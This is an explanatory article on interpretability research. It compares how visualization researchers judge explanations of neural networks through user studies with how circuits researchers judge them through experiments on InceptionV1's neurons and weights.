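# User studies and experiments on the network: two standards of evidence in interpretability research

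## The tools and the two research communities

Interpretability research is the branch of machine learning that tries to explain what goes on inside neural networks, the programs behind modern image recognition and language models. A training procedure adjusts millions of numbers in the network until its outputs are mostly right, so nobody writes the rules the network follows. Engineers can read every one of those numbers and still not know why the network classified a particular photograph as a fish.

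From about 2016, two groups of researchers tried to interpret neural networks with much the same tools, interactive displays of pictures showing what the parts of a network respond to. Visualization researchers judged a tool by what people could do with it. This can be tested with a user study, in which people use a tool or an explanation while researchers record their performance or opinions. Circuits researchers judged an explanation by whether experiments on the network supported it. In these experiments, called mechanistic validation, researchers make a claim about the network's internal workings, change some weights or activations, and check whether the network behaves as the claim implies. The two groups shared software, a favourite test network and some authors, but they worked largely separately, mainly from 2018 to 2022.

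### Neurons, weights and circuits

The favourite test network was InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, which won the classification task of the 2014 ImageNet competition. It takes in a photograph and returns a score for each of 1,000 classes, among them "fireboat", "grey whale" and "Labrador retriever". Between the photograph and the scores lie layers of neurons. A neuron is a small calculation that yields one number, its activation. It multiplies each activation in the layer below by a weight, adds up the products and replaces a negative total by zero:

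activation = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

The x's are the activations of the neurons below, and the w's are the weights. A constant term, omitted here, shifts the total. A lower neuron excites the upper one if the weight between them is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative. An image network repeats the same calculation at every position in the image, so one detector produces a sheet of activations. Researchers call this sheet a channel, and often use "neuron" loosely to mean the detector.

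*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) identified a neuron in a middle layer of InceptionV1 as a car detector. Some neurons in earlier layers respond to wheels and others to windows. Each of these is connected to the car neuron by a small grid of weights, one for each relative position. The window neurons excite the car neuron from the upper part of its field of view and the wheel neurons from the lower part, so it activates strongly when windows appear above wheels. A feature is the property of the input that a neuron responds to, in this case the presence of a car. The wheel, window and car features and the weights between them form a circuit, a subgraph of the network that, according to the people who describe it, carries out an identifiable computation.

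In the next layer, the network has no separate car neuron and instead spreads the car feature over several neurons that respond mainly to dogs. Olah and colleagues call this superposition and explain it as a way to fit more features into a layer than it has neurons. Elsewhere they found a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Such "polysemantic" neurons make circuits hard to interpret, because if two connected neurons have five meanings each, the connection between them has 25 possible interpretations. The researchers therefore define a feature more generally, as something that a direction responds to, where a direction is any weighted combination of the neurons in a layer.

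### Pictures of what a neuron responds to

The simplest way to find out what a neuron responds to is to run a large collection of photographs through the network and look at those that activate the neuron most, called its dataset examples. Their strength is that they are real and varied pictures. But if the top photographs all show dogs on a lawn, the neuron could be responding to the dogs, their fur or the grass.

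Feature visualization constructs an image instead. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, gave the standard account of the method. Training holds the photographs fixed and changes the weights, whereas feature visualization holds the weights fixed and changes the image. It starts from random noise. The computer works out, for every pixel, how much the chosen activation would rise if that pixel changed slightly; the list of these rates is the gradient. It then moves all the pixels a small step in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats:

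new image = old image + step size × gradient of the activation

Olah and colleagues took 2,560 steps of gradient ascent per image, using a variant that adapts the step size. They usually maximized the activation of a whole channel, though the same procedure works for a single neuron, a layer or a class score. In the resulting images, features grow more complex from layer to layer. The accompanying blog post, Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017), lists edges first, then textures, patterns and parts of objects.

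Plain gradient ascent, however, produces an image full of fine-grained static that excites the neuron strongly but means nothing to a person. To get a legible picture, the researcher has to regularize the process by adding constraints that favour natural-looking images. One family of constraints penalizes sharp differences between neighbouring pixels or blurs the image at each step, which suppresses genuine edges along with the noise. Another shifts, rotates and rescales the image at random before each step, so that only patterns that survive these small changes build up; the 2017 article used rotations of up to five degrees and size changes of up to five per cent. A third uses a separate model of what real photographs look like. This gives the most realistic pictures, but the viewer cannot tell which parts come from the network under study and which from the model of photographs. Every feature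 visualization therefore depends partly on the constraints the researcher chose.

The method gives a causal link because, constraints aside, whatever appears in the image is there because it raised the activation. Its weakness is that it produces one extreme case. Olah and colleagues give an example in which a single optimized image, with two eyes and downward curves, suggested a detector for the tops of dogs' heads. When they generated several images at once and rewarded differences between them, some had no eyes, and the common element was fur texture. The dataset examples, which included a spoon with the colour and texture of dog fur, broadly agreed, and the two methods together settled the question better than either would have alone.

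Researchers use saliency maps for a different purpose, to identify which part of a particular photograph was responsible for a particular output. The map is a heat map laid over the photograph, brightest at the pixels that contributed most to the class score according to some formula, often one based on the gradient. For a Labrador, it might be brightest around the head, but it would not show whether the ears, the snout or the fur made the difference. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018), in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, objected that a single pixel carries little meaning by itself, and that the usual map displays one class at a time and doesn't let the viewer probe further. They also conceded that researchers had many formulas for assigning responsibility and no clearly right one.

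### Visualization researchers and circuits researchers

Visualization research is older than deep learning and has its own conferences and its own standard for finished work, which is an interactive system built for a stated kind of user with stated needs. Its main conference is IEEE VIS, and the VISxAI workshop, held alongside it, covers visual explanations of AI. *Visual Analytics in Deep Learning* (Hohman, Kahng and colleagues, 2018) surveys the field's work on neural networks. It sorts the work by questions such as why someone would want a visualization, who would use it and at what stage, and divides users into people who build models, people who use them and non-experts. It also records whether each system's makers conducted interviews or an evaluation, and calls for better studies of whether such systems are usable and useful.

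An initiative at Google shared this outlook. On 10 July 2017 Wattenberg and Viégas (2017), in *PAIR*, announced People + AI Research, which would study what they called the "human side" of AI. Engadget's *Google’s ‘PAIR’ project wants AI and humans to get along* (2017) put the team at twelve full-time staff. Its founders, too, divided their programme by the people it was for: engineers and researchers, professionals such as doctors and farmers, and everyday users. The first release, a pair of tools called Facets, let engineers look through the data used to train a system. The tools did not examine the inside of a network, which gives some idea of how broad PAIR's interests were.

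The circuits researchers gathered around Chris Olah, who worked at Google Brain, Google's machine-learning research group, and later at OpenAI. PAIR was also part of Google Brain, according to *Fernanda Viégas*, Stanford HAI's profile of PAIR's co-leader. Olah worked on DeepDream, the hallucinatory network images of 2015, then on feature visualization, and in 2018 he began studying individual weights. By March 2020, when *Zoom In* appeared, its six authors were all at OpenAI. *Zoom In* reports thousands of hours spent studying individual neurons and proposes treating a network as biologists treat an organism, as something one can make falsifiable claims about.

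They published in Distill, an online journal whose articles date from 2016 onward. A Distill article is a web page with diagrams that respond to the reader's cursor, and many articles come with code that readers can run. This format was a considerable advantage over a printed paper for research that consisted largely of pictures. The journal had peer review and published the reviews beneath the article, some under the reviewer's name. Each article also listed who contributed the ideas, code, diagrams and prose. Distill made the two groups less separate because visualization researchers read it too, and the survey by Hohman and colleagues lists it in the same table as IEEE VIS.

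### Three interfaces to one network

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, published in Distill in March 2018, complained that machine-learning researchers had developed powerful methods but neglected the interfaces, while researchers in human-computer interaction had built interfaces without engaging deeply with the methods. The article combined the two. The reader starts from a photograph of a Labrador retriever. The page shows small feature visualizations, strongest first, in place of the column of neuron numbers and activations a programmer would see. The images show something resembling a floppy ear, a snout or a patch of fur. Another diagram lays a grid of such images over the photograph, with larger cells where the network responded more strongly. Hovering over a cell shows the classes that this position supports most. In a third diagram, hovering over a channel shows where in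 the photograph it was active, and clicking on it shows the lower channels that fed it and the higher ones it supports.

The authors estimated the strength of each link by multiplying the activation by the rate at which the output would rise if the activation rose. Since hundreds of channels are too many to look at, they also used matrix factorization to combine them into a handful of groups, computed separately for each photograph. They acknowledged that the display misleads if a neuron means different things in different images, or if the estimate of its contribution is wrong. They had a good argument for the estimate between adjacent layers, where the relation is close to linear, but for layers further apart they relied mainly on their own experience.

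A year later, Google researchers and colleagues at OpenAI published the Activation Atlas to show more of the range of features a network detects than a single photograph can reveal. For *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) ran one million images through InceptionV1 and kept, for each image, the activations of one layer at one random position. An algorithm then arranged these million lists of numbers on a plane so that similar ones lay close together. The researchers drew a grid over the plane, averaged the activations within each cell and made a feature visualization of every average. The result is a map that the reader can zoom in on. In one layer, animal heads occupy the top left; below them come fur, then legs and paws, then bare ground, which shades into beaches and open water. The reader can also pick a class and fade out everything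 that does not support it. For "fireboat", this leaves clusters that look like windows, cranes and water.

The researchers used such a map to compare two classes, "great white shark" and "grey whale". Among the icons that favoured the shark, one seemed to combine a shark's teeth and pink mouth with the red stitching of a baseball. When the researchers pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, the network's top answer changed to "great white shark". With a larger baseball, it became "baseball". They then tried sets of ten patches per comparison, each on 1,000 images, with patches of random noise as a control. The answer changed to the intended class in about two images out of five, and in about half when they chose the best corner and size. People had used the map to predict how the network would behave on new images, and the prediction held fairly often, but those people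 had made the map themselves. They noted that other comparisons yield no such patches, that they had tested only one network, and that the layout is very sensitive to the settings of the algorithm that draws it.

*Summit* (Hohman, Park and colleagues, 2019) came from a visualization group at Georgia Tech, though it used the feature-visualization software and dataset examples that Olah's group had released. Its purpose was to show how features combine to form a class. For every image in a class, the program records the most active channels in each layer and, for every channel, the five channels in the previous layer that contributed most to it. It adds up the counts over all the images, then uses a ranking algorithm first devised for web pages to pick out the most important channels and connections, which form an "attribution graph". The user finds a class on a scatter plot or in a sidebar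 that lists similar classes. The graph then opens as rows of feature visualizations, with later layers on top and thicker lines for stronger influence. Hovering over a channel shows ten dataset examples, and a slider hides the less important channels.

Their main example is the tench, a yellow-brown fish. Its graph contains detectors for fingers, hands and people from the first layers on, while fish scale detectors appear only midway through. The researchers checked the training photographs and found that most show a person holding the fish. The graph for the lionfish, which people rarely hold because of its venomous spines, has no people in it. The researchers concluded that the network uses people detectors to recognize a tench. The photographs make this plausible, but they are evidence about the data, and in this example the researchers did not switch off the hand channels to see how the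 tench score changed. The method also records only the largest contributions, so the graph shows almost no inhibition. An early version highlighted five channels that are active for every image, including one that responds to the image's frame. The researchers removed these channels and redrew all the graphs. They had presented Summit to scientists in industry and government laboratories and were still planning long-term user studies.

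Suppose someone spends an hour with Summit and comes to believe that InceptionV1 recognizes a tench partly by the hands around it. A researcher could test the person by showing them new photographs, including some of tench with no hands in sight, and counting how often they predict the network's output, compared with someone who has never used the tool. A researcher could also test the network by setting the hand channels to zero and measuring the tench score. The two results may disagree. Because hands and tench appear together in the photographs, a person may predict well from a mistaken account of the network. An accurate account of the channels may also fail to improve anyone's predictions. The two communities disagreed about which kind of result would show that people had learned something true from such an interface.

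## The case for judging explanations by user studies

Visualization researchers start from the idea that an explanation is always for someone. A diagram of wheel and window detectors explains a car neuron only to people who can read it and who understand the network better after seeing it. On this view, an explanation succeeds when it enables its audience to do something they could not do before.

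Munzner, a visualization researcher at the University of British Columbia, defined visualization systems in her 2014 textbook as pictures of data "designed to help people carry out tasks more effectively". In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) applied the same idea to machine learning, defining interpretability as the ability to explain something or present it in understandable terms "to a human". Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) made the strongest claim in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, arguing that nobody can set or measure interpretability directly. A researcher can change how many inputs a model uses, or whether its workings are visible, and then measure whether people predict the model's outputs better or catch more of its mistakes. They argued that what counts as interpretable should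 depend on how users behave, regardless of what the person who built the model finds intuitive.

Another argument for user studies starts from the purpose of explanations. Doshi-Velez and Kim pointed out that nobody needs an explanation from a machine that sorts letters by postal code. People need explanations when they cannot write down everything they want from a system. Engineers cannot list every situation in which a self-driving car might fail, and a lender may have a notion of fairness too abstract to turn into code. An explanation lets people use their judgement on what the specification leaves out, so one that doesn't improve their judgement has failed, however elegant it is.

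Doshi-Velez and Kim complained that machine-learning researchers often skipped this test. Researchers would declare that one kind of model, such as a short list of rules, was interpretable, and then compete to build the most accurate version. This seems reasonable for rule lists, but it gives no way to tell whether all short lists are equally easy to understand, or how a model that relies on a few inputs compares with one that relies on a few typical examples.

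### Matching the test to the claim

Visualization researchers had many kinds of evaluation but little guidance on when to use each. Carpendale observed in *Evaluating Information Visualizations* (2008) that empirical work had grown, but not in proportion to the field as a whole. Munzner's talk on her paper *A Nested Model for Visualization Design and Validation* (2009) listed eleven possible answers to the question "How do you show your system is good?", from measuring memory use to collecting anecdotes. To organize the methods, she divided the design of a visualization into four levels, each of which can fail in its own way and needs its own checks.

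| Level | What can go wrong | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | The intended users do not have this problem | Interview and observe them; later, see whether they adopt the tool |
| Abstraction | The tool shows them the wrong thing | Let them use it for their own work, ideally in a long field study |
| Encoding and interaction | The display does not get the information across | Justify the design from known principles of perception; measure time and errors in a laboratory study |
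| Algorithm | The program is too slow, or draws something other than the design | Analyse its running time, measure it and inspect the output |

The levels are nested, so a mistake at one level spoils everything below it. Munzner's example is early web visualizations that mapped hyperlinks to help people who felt lost online. People don't need a map of the links to find a page, so even a well-drawn map only gave them more to think about. Nesting also makes failures hard to interpret. If people do badly in a laboratory study, the designer may have shown the wrong thing or drawn the right thing badly.

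A good result in a laboratory study therefore shows less than the method's prestige suggests. It shows that the display conveys what people need for the task the researchers set, but not that anyone outside the laboratory wants to do that task. Munzner listed such mismatches between claim and test among the common faults of weak visualization papers. Researchers could test Summit's display by timing people as they look for the hand detectors in the tench graph. To learn whether engineers need such graphs at all, they would have to interview engineers and watch them work.

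The four levels of Munzner's model include checks on what the designer does with the data, but none on whether the data are right. The closest is the requirement that the algorithm draw what the design specifies. This gap matters more for neural networks than for most of her examples. A program that draws family trees starts from records of births and marriages, while the lines in Summit's graph are estimates of which channels influenced which.

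*Empirical Studies in Information Visualization* (Lam, Bertini and colleagues, 2011) sorts evaluations by what the researcher wants to find out. Four of its seven scenarios concern the activity that a tool supports: how people work in their usual surroundings, how they analyse data and reason about it, how a visualization communicates, and how people analyse data together. The other three concern the visualization itself, through users' performance, users' experience or the quality of the algorithm. *A Systematic Review on the Practice of Evaluating Visualization* (Isenberg, 2013) adapted the scenarios to classify 581 papers. For explanations of neural networks, the important distinction is between performance and experience. Asking people whether they like an explanation tells a researcher about their experience, but finding out whether it improved their work requires a separate measurement.

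Doshi-Velez and Kim similarly proposed matching tests to claims in machine learning, and cited the visualization community's insistence that a system must perform its intended task. Their scheme ranks evaluations by how close they come to real use. In an application-grounded evaluation, the intended users do the real task or part of it, as when doctors diagnose patients with the help of an explanation. In a human-grounded evaluation, such as the test with new tench photographs, people who are often not specialists do a simplified task. They might choose the better of two explanations, predict a model's output from an input and an explanation, or say how an input would have to change for the output to change. A functionally grounded evaluation has no human participants. The researcher uses a formal measure, such as the number of inputs a model relies on, as a proxy for the explanation's quality.

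Doshi-Velez and Kim considered the last kind most appropriate once experiments with people had already shown that the class of models or the measure was a good one. They also allowed it for immature methods and where experiments on people would be unethical. In practice, researchers applied the categories more loosely. *A Human-Grounded Evaluation Benchmark for Local Explanations of Machine Learning* (2018) cites ActiVis, a visual analytics tool for machine-learning experts, as an example of application-grounded evaluation because of its collaborative design process and case studies with satisfied experts. Doshi-Velez and Kim had set a much stricter standard by asking for experiments with a baseline.

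### A controlled comparison, step by step

A controlled comparison is a user study in which researchers assign people or trials to different conditions and compare measured performance. In a hypothetical example, researchers want to know whether a graph like Summit's helps people predict what InceptionV1 will do.

Each participant looks at 20 new photographs and says which of two classes the network will score higher. The researchers include photographs that the network gets wrong, because otherwise a participant could get full marks by recognizing the fish, without having learned anything about the network.

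Sixty machine-learning students who have never used the tool take part, and a computer randomly assigns them to two groups of 30. If the students could choose their group, the keenest might all pick the new tool, and their keenness would look like an effect of the tool. After random assignment, the groups differ at the start only by chance, and researchers can use statistics to estimate how large such differences usually are. Some researchers instead have every participant work under both conditions, in an order that varies from person to person. This cancels out differences between people, but what participants learn under the first condition may affect how they perform under the second.

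One group uses the graph, and the other needs a baseline. If the other group gets nothing, a good result shows only that the graph is better than no help. A tougher baseline gives that group the same amount of time with ordinary dataset examples, so any advantage has to come from the graph. Fair baselines are hard to find for whole systems, partly because designers build different tools for different tasks, according to course slides from Georgia Tech (2011). Doshi-Velez and Kim recommended comparing with explanations written by people.

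The outcome is the percentage of photographs on which a participant correctly predicts the network's preference. The researchers register this measure, their hypothesis and their planned analysis before collecting data. Otherwise, they could record accuracy, speed, confidence and satisfaction and report whichever favoured the tool.

Suppose the group with the graph averages 82% and the baseline group 74%. Within each group, the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around the average, is 12 points. The difference is 8 points, but another 60 students would have given a somewhat different figure. The usual way to express this uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval, calculated by a method that captures the true difference in 95 out of 100 repeated studies:

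difference ± t × standard deviation × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

The n's are the group sizes, and t is a multiplier close to 2 that grows a little for small groups. With 30 people in each group:

8 ± 2.0 × 12 × √(1/30 + 1/30) = 8 ± 6.2

The interval runs from about 2 to 14 points, so the tool probably helps, but the benefit could be trivial or large. With the same averages and only 9 people in each group, the margin grows to 12 points and the interval runs from about −4 to 20. The tool could then do slight harm or help a lot, so it would be a mistake to report this result as evidence that the tool makes no difference.

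Researchers can work out in advance how many people they need. If the true difference is 8 points, a study with 9 people per group has only about a one in four chance of producing an interval that excludes zero. This chance is called the study's power. To raise it to the customary 80%, they need about 37 people per group.

The researchers also have to treat students, rather than answers, as the independent units. The 60 students give 1,200 answers, but answers from the same student tend to be alike because some students are better at the task than others. Treating all 1,200 as independent would narrow the interval to about 3 to 13 points and make the result look more certain than it is. Even the correct interval reflects only chance in which students took part. Another set of 20 photographs might give a different result, and the researchers would need to vary the photographs too to account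 for that.

### A visible model that made people worse at catching mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues at Microsoft Research ran four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people in total, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The paper appeared in 2021 at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction.

The researchers tested a linear regression, which is much simpler than a neural network. It predicts an apartment's price by multiplying each of the apartment's features by a fixed number and adding up the results. This allowed the researchers to show the whole model on the screen. A saliency map may misrepresent the network it describes, but here the explanation was the model itself, so if it failed to help, inaccuracy could not be the reason.

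In the first experiment, 1,250 people estimated the prices of apartments on Manhattan's Upper West Side. The researchers varied whether the model used two facts or eight about each apartment, and whether participants saw the model's formula or only its predictions. This made four groups of about 250 people, and a fifth group worked without a model. The two-fact model added $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot. Everyone saw the same apartments and all eight facts about each. The two models' predictions, rounded to the nearest $100,000, were the same for all but one of the test apartments.

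Participants practised on ten apartments, learning the real price each time, and went on to twelve new ones. For each new apartment they guessed what the model would predict, saw the prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. If m is the model's prediction, g the participant's guess at it, e the participant's own estimate and a the actual price, the researchers measured:

simulation error = |m − g|, deviation = |m − e|, prediction error = |a − e|

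The study was designed with enough participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a true $50,000 difference in deviation between the visible two-fact model and the hidden eight-fact one.

As the researchers had expected, people who saw the two-fact formula were the best at guessing the model's predictions. But they did not follow those predictions significantly more closely than people with the hidden eight-fact model did (p = 0.5, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about half the time). On ordinary apartments, the model was more accurate than the people who adjusted its predictions, so they would have done better by following it.

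The researchers used the last two apartments to test whether people would follow the model when it was wrong. One was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, and the other was made up, with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced both too high because it ignored the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms. On the three-bathroom apartment, people who could see the formula stayed closer to the model's prediction than people who could not (p = 0.003). On the two-bathroom apartment, people who saw the formula made larger errors than people who did not, and people with no model did better on average than people who had one.

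The researchers set out to test the common intuition that someone who can see how a model works will notice when it goes wrong. They had registered no prediction about the direction of the effect, since a person who understands a model might also trust it more. A repeat with 750 new people, and prices cut to a tenth to bring them closer to the American median, gave the same pattern. In a third experiment, 1,000 people priced every apartment before they saw any model, and seeing the formula no longer did any detectable harm. In a fourth, 800 people used the two-fact model, and half of them saw a message in red saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the formula again corrected the model less when there was no message, but the difference was no longer significant when the message appeared.

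Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggested that the extra numbers overloaded people, who then overlooked the odd apartment. The last experiment fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because the message told people where to look and would have helped whatever had caused the oversight. All the odd apartments also tested the same flaw, the price of a bathroom. The main finding is more secure, since it appeared in three of the four experiments and disappeared when people had to form their own opinion first. Examining the model alone would not have produced this finding. The formula was short, accurate as a description and easy to simulate, yet people who saw it made worse decisions about the cases where they most needed to overrule it.

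### Objections from within the field

The apartment study also exposed a weakness in user studies. Predicting a model's output is one of the standard simplified tasks, and the people who did it best made no better decisions. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) examined this problem directly in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*. They showed people 24 photographs of meals and asked whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients. A simulated AI, right in 75% of cases, gave either four similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had recognized as an explanation.

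In one experiment, 183 people predicted what the AI would decide about a meal. This is a proxy task, a stand-in for the work that the AI is supposed to support. In a separate experiment, 102 people made the decision themselves, most of them with the AI's recommendation and an explanation. The people predicting the AI preferred the version that showed similar meals, by 62% to 38%, while those making the decision preferred the list of ingredients, by 63% to 37%. Yet when the AI was wrong, the people making the decision gave the right answer 63% of the time with similar meals and only 48% of the time with the ingredients. Choosing the design they preferred would therefore have left users more exposed to the AI's errors.

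The researchers suspected that mental effort was responsible. People who have to predict the AI must study its explanation, while people with a decision to make can skip it and accept the recommendation. In a further study, 11 people thought aloud while making the decision themselves, and eight of them preferred the similar meals, like the people in the proxy task. Thinking aloud had perhaps made them pay more attention than they normally would, which would be a problem for anyone who evaluates interfaces this way.

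The evidence is stronger against opinions than against proxy tasks. In the proxy task, people predicted the AI's answers equally well with either kind of explanation, and in the real task their overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two kinds either. The proxy task missed a difference that appeared only when the AI was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues still supported user studies, but recommended measuring performance on the real task and using opinions as a supplement. They had found the problem by running a user study, and in the real task explanations of either kind raised accuracy from 68% to 74%. Because such studies are slow and expensive, they also called for research into why the results differ, to help design a cheaper test that predicts the real outcome.

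Another objection is that crowd workers, though plentiful and cheap, may have little in common with the people who will use an explanation. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had a good reason to recruit them, since many ordinary people have thought about buying a home and may one day use a model to price it. But they warned that data scientists or domain experts might behave differently. They themselves, for example, designed the trap apartments by reading the formula and noticing how much it would add for an extra bathroom, so the display that hampered their participants had helped them find the model's flaw.

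Doshi-Velez and Kim defended using lay participants to study general questions, such as which kinds of explanation people can follow under severe time pressure. To draw conclusions about specialists, researchers would have to know which simplified tasks keep the essential features of the real task, which they listed as an open problem. Their defence is therefore weak for a tool like the Activation Atlas, whose likely users already know what a layer and an activation are. A study of crowd workers could show whether they can read the map, but it would be weak evidence of whether the map helps someone who builds networks.

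Short sessions may also miss what experts gain from a tool over time. In a 2004 paper, summarized in Georgia Tech course slides (2015), the human-computer interaction researcher Catherine Plaisant described how analysts look at the same data from different angles over a long period, and how a good tool may answer questions they did not know they had. Researchers cannot include such questions in a user study's test. A 30-minute session would also reveal little about a tool meant for work like that of Olah's group, which spent thousands of hours on individual neurons.

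Visualization researchers answer this objection with field studies, in which they watch people use a finished tool for their own work. Munzner's example was LiveRAC, a computer-monitoring system whose designers followed how staff at a large web-hosting company used it. She considered such studies the main way to check whether a tool shows people the right thing, and thought they were far too rare. A less demanding substitute is the expert case study, an account of how one or a few specialists used a tool and what they concluded. Either method can reveal a discovery that no one had planned for, but both lack most of the advantages of a controlled comparison, because without a second group researchers cannot tell whether the expert would have made the same discovery with a spreadsheet.

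Correll (2020) took this doubt much further in a position paper, *What Do We Actually Learn from Evaluations in the “Heroic Era” of Visualization?*, which names Munzner and Lam and colleagues as sources of the thinking he disputes. He criticized design studies, in which visualization researchers build a tool for specialists in another field and evaluate it with them. He imagined that scientists find a cure for cancer using a tool called CancerVis, and then varied what the evaluation showed. In one version, the tool solved a problem that only these scientists have. In another, any student with a textbook would have designed the same tool. In a third, the scientists would have found the cure sooner in Excel, and in a fourth, they found it only because they happened to move the sliders in the right order. The tool helped to cure cancer every time, but other visualization researchers would learn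 something different from each version, and in some cases almost nothing. Correll concluded that whether a system works may be the least interesting thing about it for the field.

Correll considered the reply that design studies are like medical case reports, which teach little individually but a good deal when collected. He thought this was reasonable in principle but unconvincing in practice, because visualization researchers measure different things in different ways and seldom share their data. He also asked why anyone should demand a careful evaluation if its only purpose is to show that one group of collaborators was satisfied.

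Correll's argument has limits, some of which he stated himself. He relied on thought experiments and did not try to count how often real projects go wrong in these ways. He also excluded experiments on how people perceive graphics. His complaint is much weaker against a study like the one on apartment prices, which changed one property of the display, held the model constant, and tested an expectation that many designers share. His proposals also favor studies of this kind. He wanted comparisons with simple existing tools, which he likened to placebos, as well as standard measures, published failures, and systems designed to test a theory.

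Three years earlier, Doshi-Velez and Kim had outlined a way to combine the results of separate studies. They imagined a large table with real tasks as its rows, explanation methods as its columns and measured performance in the cells. Patterns in the table would show which tasks are alike, and so which methods are worth trying on a new task. They acknowledged that the table would be expensive to fill, since every cell requires an evaluation in a real application.

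## The case for judging explanations by experiments on the network

Researchers cannot tell from a user study whether someone who predicts a network's answers also has the right account of how the network reaches them. Circuits researchers wanted evidence about the account itself. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues argued for this standard by comparing interpretability to a natural science. Olah had already presented the ideas to visualization researchers in a keynote at VISxAI in 2019.

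Olah and colleagues drew on Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science who distinguished fields that share a framework from fields that do not yet have one. They placed interpretability in the second group because its researchers did not agree on what to study, which methods to use or how to evaluate the results. Researchers with a background in deep learning often wanted a benchmark, a standard test that scores interpretability methods, while those from human-computer interaction often wanted user studies. Olah and colleagues proposed natural science, with its falsifiable claims, as a third model.

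Olah and colleagues complained that existing standards tended to measure whether a method was useful rather than "whether we're learning true statements". They thought this was understandable, because a whole network is so complicated that it is hard to say anything reliably true about it, or even to decide which statements are worth testing. They proposed starting with circuits of perhaps a dozen features, because someone who understands such a circuit should be able to predict the effects of editing its weights.

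Take the car neuron, simplified and with invented numbers. Suppose the window neuron has an activation of 5 and a weight of 0.8, the wheel neuron has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.6, and everything else adds −1:

max(0, 0.8 × 5 + 0.6 × 4 − 1) = 5.4

If a researcher sets the wheel weight to zero, the activation falls to 3. Olah and colleagues noted that, for small enough circuits, statements about behaviour become questions of mathematics. But this also means that the prediction hardly tests the explanation, since the sum would be the same if the "wheel" neuron responded to dinner plates. Only predictions that go beyond the sum could fail and so test the explanation. If the lower neurons do detect windows and wheels, turning the grids of weights upside down should produce a neuron that responds to wheels above windows. If the network relies on the car neuron to recognize cars, setting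 that neuron to zero should lower the network's scores for cars.

Olah and colleagues admitted that this rigour has a drawback, because a claim about a circuit covers much less than a claim about the whole network. They hoped that researchers could eventually break statements about the whole network down into statements about circuits. They also didn't want to dismiss qualitative evidence, and pointed out that the first drawings of cells changed biology without testing a hypothesis. Their article made three deliberately speculative claims: that networks consist of meaningful features, that weights connect these features into meaningful circuits, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks. They had only anecdotal evidence for the last claim, such as curve detectors in four well-known image networks.

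Another reason to test the network directly is that networks and people often solve the same problem differently, as a later review, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), points out. Image networks may recognize an elephant by its hide rather than its shape. One small network learned to do clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 = 2, using a Fourier transform, which represents numbers as combinations of waves. Researchers understood this only in retrospect. If networks work in such unfamiliar ways, the features that make an explanation feel natural to people may also make it wrong, so their satisfaction with it is poor evidence that it is correct.

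The review divides reverse engineering into three steps: breaking the network into parts, describing what each part does, and testing the description. If the test fails, either the division or the description needs revision. The review defines understanding a network's decisions as being able to use knowledge of the network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve other practical goals. This definition would also suit a paper on user studies. Wattenberg, who had helped to announce PAIR in 2017, is one of the review's many authors. Under the review's definition, experiments on the network are needed to check the knowledge, but someone must also be able to use it.

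### Seven arguments about ten neurons

Olah and colleagues used a family of neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1 as their main example. They claimed that each neuron detects curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, at a different orientation from the others. Curves were a good choice for persuading sceptics because they lie between edges, which most researchers accepted that networks detect, and ears or faces, which many doubted. Curves are also easy to draw, and only a few layers separate these neurons from the image.

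The article gives seven arguments, which differ in what the researchers changed:

| Argument | What the researchers did | What they changed |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualization | Optimized images to activate each neuron, and got curves | The image |
| Dataset examples | Looked at photographs that activate each neuron | Nothing |
| Synthetic examples | Drew curves, straight lines and corners and recorded the activations | The image |
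| Joint tuning | Rotated photographs until one neuron stopped responding and the next began | The image |
| Feature implementation | Read a method for detecting curves from the weights leading into the neurons | Nothing |
| Feature use | Checked that later neurons use the curves to detect circles, spirals and similar shapes | Nothing |
| Handwritten circuit | Wrote the weights of a new network by hand and compared its curve detectors with the originals | A separate network |

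Of the seven arguments, three are experiments on the input, three are observations, and the last tests the researchers' description by building something from it. None involves changing a weight or an activation inside InceptionV1. This is a broader notion of evidence than the article's remark about editing weights suggests, and much of it comes from neuroscience. Olah and colleagues believed the arguments together met the standards neuroscientists use for similar claims about brain cells.

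*Zoom In* describes a dog-head circuit that runs through four layers. One pathway detects heads facing left and another detects heads facing right. The two inhibit each other until a later neuron combines them into a detector for heads facing either way. The article left the test of editing this circuit to a future publication. But in a 2020 conference talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah cited two results to explain how the researchers knew they weren't fooling themselves. In one, they edited the network by removing the detector for right-facing heads and necks, and it then misclassified animals facing right. This is direct evidence that the network depends on the detector. To show that the detector is specific to direction, researchers would also need to check that removing it leaves the classification of left-facing animals largely unaffected.

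### Does feature visualization establish a causal link?

*Zoom In* claims that feature visualization "establishes a causal link" because everything in the optimized image is there to make the neuron respond more. Whether this is right depends on which causal link one means.

*A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2024) connects circuits research with a philosophical definition of causation that goes back to James Woodward. On this definition, x causes y if an intervention on x changes y, provided the intervention does not also change other things that could affect y. Feature visualization intervenes on the image and changes the activation. The dispute is about whether the curve in the image is responsible for that change. Nobody disputes that the image affects the activation, since the network calculates the activation from the image.

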